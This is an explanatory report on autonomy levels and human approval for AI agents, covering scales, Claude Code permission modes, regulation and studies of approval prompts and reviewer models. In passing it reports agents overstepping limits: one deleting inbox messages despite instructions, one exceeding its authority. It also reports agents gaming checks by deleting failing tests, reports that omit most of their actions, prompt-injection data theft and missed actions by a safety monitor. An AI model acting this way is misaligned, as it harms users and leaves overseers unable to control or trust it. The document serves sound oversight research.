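Both companies describe their restrictions as temporary. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until its safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't explained what those improvements would be. Anthropic will keep its evaluations offline until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Neither company has attached a number or a date to its condition, or given outsiders a say in whether it has been met.

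A firmer commitment could follow the model of the FDA's change control plans for medical software, in which a manufacturer must state in advance which test a change has to pass. An AI company could promise, for example, to restore access only after its staff had stopped simulated escapes within 30 minutes in a series of unannounced drills, and its blocking tools had caught a set of cases that the tools' developers had never seen. An outside evaluator could run both tests.

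One reason to keep the conditions flexible is that a threshold that suits one model may be too low for the next. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but acknowledges that more capable models may find unknown weaknesses. A successful test would therefore justify restoring access only for the models tested, and a company would have to repeat the test for each major new model.

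## What are supervised autonomy levels, and who sets them?

An autonomy level defines which decisions an agent makes and which a person makes. Levels range from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts without approval. Even an agent with tools and an internet connection may have to stop and wait for a person, and somebody has to decide how often.

Engineers used such scales long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale in 1978 for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In the version that later writers usually quote, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while at level 6 it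 goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. The difference matters most when the person is distracted, because the computer at level 6 will act even if the person doesn't respond.

The best-known scale is SAE J3016, which the engineering association SAE International publishes for driving automation and which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the driver can look away but must take over on request. A level 4 system needs no human backup within stated conditions, such as certain streets in good weather, and level 5 removes those conditions. An autonomy level for a car or an agent therefore means little without a description of where the system may operate.

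### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement. Each of their five levels takes its name from the user's role:

| Level | The user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Mostly the user, with help from the agent | Before anything the user hasn't requested or approved |
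| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Both, often at the same time | When it gets stuck, or the user takes over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | The agent | When it needs the user's knowledge or preferences, or the user pauses it |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | The agent | When it can't get past an obstacle alone, or reaches an action that needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | The agent | Only when the user presses an emergency off-switch |

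In the library update, a developer acting as operator reads the release notes, decides to move to datekit 3.0 and changes the version number. When the developer opens a file that uses the old function name, the agent suggests the new one, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion.

As a collaborator, the developer directly edits the agent's draft plan. The developer might handle the changes to the tests, where a careless edit could hide a fault, and leave the rest of the program to the agent. The two work in parallel, and the developer can take over the agent's part at any time.

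At level 3, the agent does the whole job but asks the developer about decisions only they can make, such as whether the program must still work with the older version of datekit. The developer can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work directly.

At level 4, the agent makes that decision itself. It stops only for things like a missing password or an action the developer has marked for approval, such as uploading the branch. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a report. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm.

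A level 5 agent would update the library, repair the program and upload the result while the developer reads a log. If the download failed, it would keep trying other approaches. Claude's persistence in Anthropic's evaluations shows why this is risky when nobody can redirect the agent.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy level separately from its capability. They describe one agent at all five levels, keeping its model, tools, computer and request the same and changing only how it interacts with its user. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, and a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task.

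An earlier scale connects autonomy and capability more closely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI systems get more capable. The two views are compatible because capability limits which levels are useful, and the developer chooses among those. A model that can't finish three steps correctly is of little use at level 4, but a company doesn't have to run even its best model at that level.

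However, levels 3 and 4 also depend on the model's judgement. At level 3, the agent has to recognise when the user would have a useful opinion, and at level 4 it has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions. An agent instructed to consult the user may not do so, for the reasons already described. The harness can stop the agent before it uploads a branch, because it can identify that call, but it can't identify every moment when the developer would want a say.

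In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to enforce approvals through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. The advice appears in a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through chat apps.

### Autonomy certificates

If autonomy is a design choice, others need a way to find out what the developer chose. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. A government institute, a non-profit or a company could issue them.

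The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is modelled on a safety case and presents evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or send the case back for revision. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, though Feng and colleagues expect renewals after small changes to be quick.

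A certificate would help evaluators decide what to test. They might focus on long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and check whether an agent at level 2 or 3 asks for feedback at the right times. It would also help developers combine agents from different companies. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for orders, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or debug it.

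Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if its score reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a person or another AI system helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and so on down the levels. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed to reach the threshold.

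This test doesn't fit well with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. An agent that never consults anyone and is bad at its job is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, but it would fail the first round and receive a lower level because it needed help to succeed. The low rating could then reassure people about an agent that acts alone and makes many mistakes. The test also measures whether the agent finishes its tasks, so an agent that passed by deleting a failing software test could still reach level 5. An issuer would do better to record which actions the agent takes without asking and whether it waits when it is supposed to.

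Many products would also be awkward to certify because users can change the level mid-task. A certificate that states a maximum level would have to assume the most permissive setting, unless the company had disabled it. No organisation seems to be issuing these certificates yet.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code offers six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes. Anthropic doesn't use Feng and colleagues' levels, so the matches in the last column are approximate:

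| Mode | What Claude does without asking the user | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Operator, except that the agent plans |
| Plan | Reads files and runs exploratory commands, but edits nothing until the user approves a plan | Collaborator or consultant |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the project and runs common file commands | Between consultant and approver |
| Auto | Almost everything, while a second model checks riskier actions | Approver |
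| Don't ask | Uses tools approved in advance, and refuses the rest | Observer, with limited reach |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, without checks | Observer |

Plan mode covers two levels because a developer can either rewrite the plan in a text editor, as a collaborator would, or tell Claude what to change, as a consultant would. None of the modes is strictly level 5, since the user can switch modes at any time.

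Auto mode is the hardest to assign to a level. The second model decides most approvals, but it isn't the agent's user in Feng and colleagues' sense, because it didn't request the work. Anthropic also designed auto mode to discourage Claude from stopping to ask clarifying questions. The developer is therefore much less involved than in Manual mode, even though the second model still checks many actions.

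For the library update, auto mode would normally let Claude change the version number, install datekit 3.0 and upload the branch. By default, it blocks Claude from approving its own proposal or merging one that no person has approved. It also blocks edits that disable a security test, such as a login check, but the published list of blocked actions doesn't include disabling ordinary tests, so a deleted date test might get through. Auto mode also lets Claude upload changes straight to the main branch unless the repository's settings prevent it. A developer who wants to see every upload first can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask.

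The developer can also say "wait until I review" in the conversation. The second model treats this as a reason to block the action, even if Claude thinks the condition has been met. But the second model relies on rereading the conversation each time, and the software may drop that message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Who chooses the mode

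Several parties can set the same agent's autonomy level. The supplier chooses the default, which many users never change. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, developers had to switch it on with a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By September 2026 it was the default for individual and team plans, and by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual mode remains the default for automated runs and for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data.

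A company can set a different default for its staff or remove auto mode, and within those limits a developer can switch modes with a keystroke. A project's own settings file can make sessions start in plan mode but can't turn on auto mode or bypass permissions. Otherwise, a stranger could raise the agent's autonomy by putting a settings file in a repository that the developer downloads. Claude also can't change its own mode when asked.

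Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells people to use it where they trust the general direction of a task. That advice is reasonable for people who have chosen the mode, but a default also applies to people who haven't thought about it. A company with sensitive systems should therefore set the level itself.

### How to choose a level

IMDA separates the factors that make a mistake worse from those that make it more likely. A mistake is worse if the agent handles sensitive data, can change things as well as read them, or takes irreversible actions. An agent that schedules a meeting for the wrong day can move it, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complex, the agent reads material from outsiders, or it chooses its own steps instead of following a fixed procedure. Autonomy is therefore both a risk factor to assess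 and something to set once the other factors are known.

In the framework's first version, from January 2026, IMDA suggests requiring human approval before high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, and when the agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, such as approval for purchases above a certain price.

Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, applied this kind of reasoning to its own IT support. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into a tier where the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between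 two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The boundaries between such tiers need care. Dayos put access requests in the first tier and changes to permissions in the last, yet granting someone access usually means changing a permission. Reversing an action also does not always undo its harm. A company can reset a password again, but if the first reset let an impostor into an account, the impostor may already have copied everything in it. A reviewer audits a sample of the first tier only every two weeks, so an intruder could remain in the system for at least that long.

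A rough calculation can help with individual actions. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *q* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer would catch, *L* the loss from one that goes ahead, and *c* the cost of stopping for approval. The stop is worthwhile if:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of the agent's library updates contain a serious fault, the developer would catch 80% of those, and each stop for approval costs $1 of the developer's time. If the agent only opens a proposal, colleagues will review it later, so a faulty one might cost $20 in wasted effort. The stop would then save an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.32, which is less than it costs. If the agent puts the change straight into live software, where a fault costs $5,000, the stop saves an average of $80. These numbers are invented, but when costs differ in this way, it can be reasonable to let the same agent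 work alone until the last step and then wait for approval. A stop saves very little if the developer catches few of the faults (a low *q*). The next section covers how well people review such requests.

### What should justify a higher level

The most useful evidence for deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy is a record of it doing the same kind of work at a lower level, including what the person supervising it changed or refused. This record has to be long to rule out rare faults. If a developer has carefully reviewed 300 uploads and found nothing seriously wrong, the true rate of serious faults could still be about 1%, because at that rate the probability of 300 good uploads in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 uploads without a serious fault. Few companies can collect that much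 evidence about a rare disaster, so they should keep requiring the agent to stop for approval before actions that could cause one, or reduce what the agent can reach.

The record also has to include the conditions that cause trouble. Agents are more likely to overreach when their ordinary tools fail, so a month in which every service worked is little evidence of how they will behave when some don't. A record without any attacks doesn't show how an agent responds to prompt injection. A new model or tool weakens the evidence, just as it would invalidate one of Feng and colleagues' certificates.

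Lowering the level should require much less evidence than raising it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lowers it automatically if the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode then pauses, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Approving the next action resumes auto mode, though, so the user may not spend long at the lower level.

### What a single number leaves out

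Most agents work at several levels in one task. During the library update in auto mode, Claude edits ordinary project files without review, the second model screens most commands, and the developer approves the upload if a rule requires it. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each its own level. A company could similarly specify a level for each type of action, which would be more useful than describing the whole agent as level 3 or 4.

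An autonomy level is also a poor guide to what the agent can access. Feng and colleagues call an agent's capacity to act its "agency" and treat it as a separate control. Their example is an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator. IMDA makes the same distinction. One of its example software agents can search and read any file without asking but can't change anything, while another can browse the web and modify files but needs approval at each step. The first has more autonomy but would probably do less damage if something went wrong.

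The scales also disagree, so a level number is risky in a contract or company policy if the scale isn't named. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the roles describe the AI system, so a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent does most of the work. The two scales, which *Defining AI Agents* compares side by side, also put "collaborator" at different levels, 3 in Morris and colleagues' scale and 2 in Feng and colleagues'.

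IMDA cites Feng and colleagues but has only four levels. Its second level combines their levels 2 and 3, letting a person take over the agent's work or pause it and request changes. Its top level also restricts human involvement less. Feng and colleagues' observer can only switch the agent off, whereas IMDA's top level only removes the need for approval, and the company may audit the agent afterwards. A supplier that promised an agent "with human observation" could mean either of these top levels.

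### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that developers should not build agents at the top of the scale. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), they examine how each level of autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Mistakes accumulate over many steps, a hijacked agent can do more, and people have fewer chances to notice a problem. They cite a 1980 incident in which US warning computers falsely reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

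The paper is an argument about values and doesn't measure accident rates, so it can't show how quickly risk grows from one level to the next. It also defines full autonomy differently from Feng and colleagues. The top level of Mitchell's scale is an agent that writes and runs new code by itself. Codex does that whenever it writes and runs a test, though its sandbox limits the consequences.

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see two possible exceptions. The work may be so complex that people would add more errors than they removed, as happened with human players in advanced chess. Or the agent may operate in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect anything outside. The second exception depends on the isolation working, and in 2026 isolation failed in both laboratories.

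Another reply is that supervision doesn't scale. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical for large organisations, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps on one request would occupy its supervisor all day. This is a reason to let an agent work without asking for approval, but Mitchell and her colleagues' case is strongest against removing the means to intervene. A company can let an agent update libraries all night without approval and still be able to pause it, correct it and undo its changes. Keeping that ability sacrifices fairly little, and it is hard to think of a good reason to give it up outside a sealed simulation.

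### Laws and standards

The strongest legal requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

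Article 14 sets no autonomy levels and doesn't generally require approval for each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two qualified people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A true level 5 agent would be hard to reconcile with the article, because its user could stop it but couldn't override individual decisions. An agent that updates software libraries would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

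None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Singapore's framework is already in use but is voluntary. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance for organisations. After more than 60 companies commented, IMDA published a new version in May 2026 that adds risk factors such as the use of other companies' agents. The framework holds organisations responsible for the actions of the agents they deploy, whatever autonomy level the supplier set as the default.

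In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, under which organisations define and document how people will oversee their systems. NIST did not write it with today's agents in mind. In early 2026 it requested information on securing agents and began an initiative on agent standards, but it doesn't seem to have finished a standard on how much supervision agents need.

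OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, is more specific. Its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which it divides into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In one example, a prompt injection makes an assistant that summarises a user's email forward private messages to an attacker. The developer could have chosen an email tool that can't send, given the assistant a read-only credential, or required the user to press "send" on every message. Only the last measure depends on the user paying attention. OWASP's advice has no legal force, but it is the easiest of these texts for a developer to apply.

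## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

An approval prompt pauses an agent before an action until a person allows or refuses it. Agents at the approver level defined by Feng and colleagues depend on these prompts for their most consequential actions. The calculation in the last section assumed that a developer would catch 80% of serious faults, but recent experiments suggest that people who answer one prompt after another catch far fewer.

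### What a prompt has to achieve

An approval prompt works only if the person sees the action before it happens, understands its effect, has time to judge it and is willing to refuse.

The harness, the software that runs the agent, has to block each action until the person approves it, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

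Even an enforced prompt may give the person too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 of those the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Approving `run_tests` in the library update carries the same risk.

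In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had told the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This results from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because there are so many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

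*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people's willingness to refuse an action depends on whether it is dangerous, whether it matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. How closely they watch an agent depends on how much they trust it, how much time they have and how tired they are.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Psychologists studying aviation have described a similar problem called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some people in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, they missed it more often than people without the aid did. They also often followed its wrong advice even when their instruments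 contradicted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent also gradually weakens the abilities needed to oversee it.

Yan's study is the most direct independent test of approval prompts for agents. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

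| | Person approves every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of prompts about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

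Some approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want. Excluding that action, the approval rate in the first group falls from 40% to 32%. But 35% of that group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet unrelated to the task.

People who saw fewer prompts didn't refuse more often, which is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. But the study took about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day. The participants also had no real money or data at risk. The comparison with the third group is weaker because Yan recruited some of that group later, without random assignment.

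Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers, distinguishes this perceived oversight from behavioural oversight (what people do to check the work) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix a fault). A survey that asks people how carefully they supervise an agent measures only perceived oversight.

Watching an agent continuously has problems too. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Human supervision helped the agents avoid more of these tricks, but it increased the supervisors' mental workload and narrowed their attention, so the teams still fell for some. Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is also hard. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people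 missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long records of those actions.

### What Anthropic's usage logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from real work in late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from two sources. Claude Code provided complete sessions, but mostly for programming. Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, covered many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could study only separate tool calls, of which it sampled 998,481. Claude classified the data because privacy limits prevented staff from reading it.

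New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, which partly supports this explanation. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

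But the logs can't show whether experienced users are any safer. Careful and careless approvals look the same. A user may interrupt before or after the damage is done, and a session without interruptions may still contain a fault that nobody noticed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action.

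The API figures have similar limits. About 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But the figure leaves out any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

Experienced users also need accurate information to know when to step in. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that coding agents' reports on their own work mentioned only about one action in eleven, so a developer who reads only the report will miss most of what the agent did.

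Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action and should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The experiments support the first part of this advice, but the usage study doesn't show that monitoring prevents more harm than approval does.

### Hiding a dangerous command among the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring how well people review requires including an action they should refuse.

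Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, people had refused only 6, or about 5%. Adding a tired reviewer to auto mode would therefore have blocked few additional commands in this test.

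The testers used a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting real work. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that did better. But the gap is very large, and the decline during a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

### Asking only at a boundary

A company can reduce prompts by putting the agent in a sandbox and asking a person only when the agent tries to act outside it. During the library update, the agent could edit the program and run the tests freely, and the developer would see a prompt only if, say, the installer tried to contact an unfamiliar address. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

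The remaining prompts may also be easier to judge, because each is a request for an exception to a known limit. But Anthropic's figure only counts prompts, so it doesn't show whether people reviewed the remaining ones more carefully, or whether any of the actions that no longer needed approval were harmful. The developer can still approve a bad address by mistake.

### Letting a second model judge actions

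In auto mode, most actions other than reading files and editing them inside the project first go through a fast filter, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The filter either allows an action or flags it, and it errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which may contain injected instructions. It therefore sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewing model can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

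Anthropic has published how often auto mode misses a dangerous action and how often it raises a false alarm by blocking a harmless one:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed actions among 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its authority | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed actions among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

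The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Even a 0.4% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. Auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, and miss 2. False alarms do little harm if Claude finds another way to do the work, which Anthropic says it usually does.

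The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposal doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

These are the company's own measurements, and an independent test was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (19.8%). It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that should go to the reviewing model. These rates imply that about 51 of the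 115 missed actions never reached the model, so better judgement by the model wouldn't have stopped them.

Ji and colleagues and Anthropic used different tasks in their tests, so their results don't contradict each other. The 81% comes from unusually difficult cases and isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't tell us how well people would judge ambiguous ones, where knowing what they meant should help them most.

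Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. This is probably due mostly to the models' own resistance to prompt injection, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode's checks.

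The practical advantage of auto mode is clearer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Auto mode is an obvious improvement for anyone who would otherwise turn off permission checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### A calculation with fewer prompts

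Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a developer receives 100 prompts a day, one of which is for a dangerous action. The developer spends 5 seconds on each and has a 10% chance of catching the dangerous one. A well-chosen boundary cuts the prompts to 15, and the developer spends a minute on each. The boundary isn't perfect, so there is a 90% chance that the dangerous action is among the 15. If it is, the developer has an 80% chance of catching it.

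| | 100 quick reviews | 100 careful reviews | 15 careful reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per prompt | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time per day | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Chance that the developer sees the dangerous action | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of catching it if seen | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Overall chance of catching it | 10% | 80% | 72% |

Reviewing 15 prompts carefully takes less than 7 minutes longer than rushing through 100 and makes the developer about seven times as likely to catch the dangerous action. Reviewing all 100 carefully would catch slightly more, but few people would spend 100 minutes a day on it, and their attention would probably fade.

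The result depends on how many dangerous actions the boundary sends to the developer and how many of those the developer catches. If the developer caught only 60% of the dangerous actions among the 15 prompts, close to the rate in Yan's first group, the overall chance of catching a dangerous action would be 54%. If the boundary sent only one dangerous action in eight to the developer, the chance would fall to 10%, no better than before, so a short list of prompts is useful only if it includes enough of the dangerous actions.

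Even at 72%, the developer would miss between five and six dangerous actions over 20 working days, so the sandbox still has to limit the damage those actions can do.

### Keeping approval for rare, irreversible actions

Approval is most useful before irreversible actions, because a check afterwards comes too late. IMDA also recommends approval for these actions. They seem rare enough for people to review properly. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls a day would need approval about four times a day. The rate will vary between jobs, and an agent that answers customers' emails would need approval far more often.

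Some evidence suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern, but they show that users don't approve everything out of habit.

Someone has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. These should probably include reading private files, since nobody can take back information that an agent has passed on. In Yan's study, 35% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant read private messages it didn't need.

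A good prompt for one of these actions would describe the effect in plain language and indicate whether the user had asked for it. For the library update, the prompt might show the developer the harness's list of changed tests and a note that merging the proposal will put datekit 3.0 into live software. It shouldn't include a "don't ask again" button.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests having a second person review the most consequential actions. This helps most if the second person checks the action independently, since someone who sees that a colleague has approved it may simply agree. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If a company couldn't survive a single wrong approval of an action, it should not give the agent permission to take that action.
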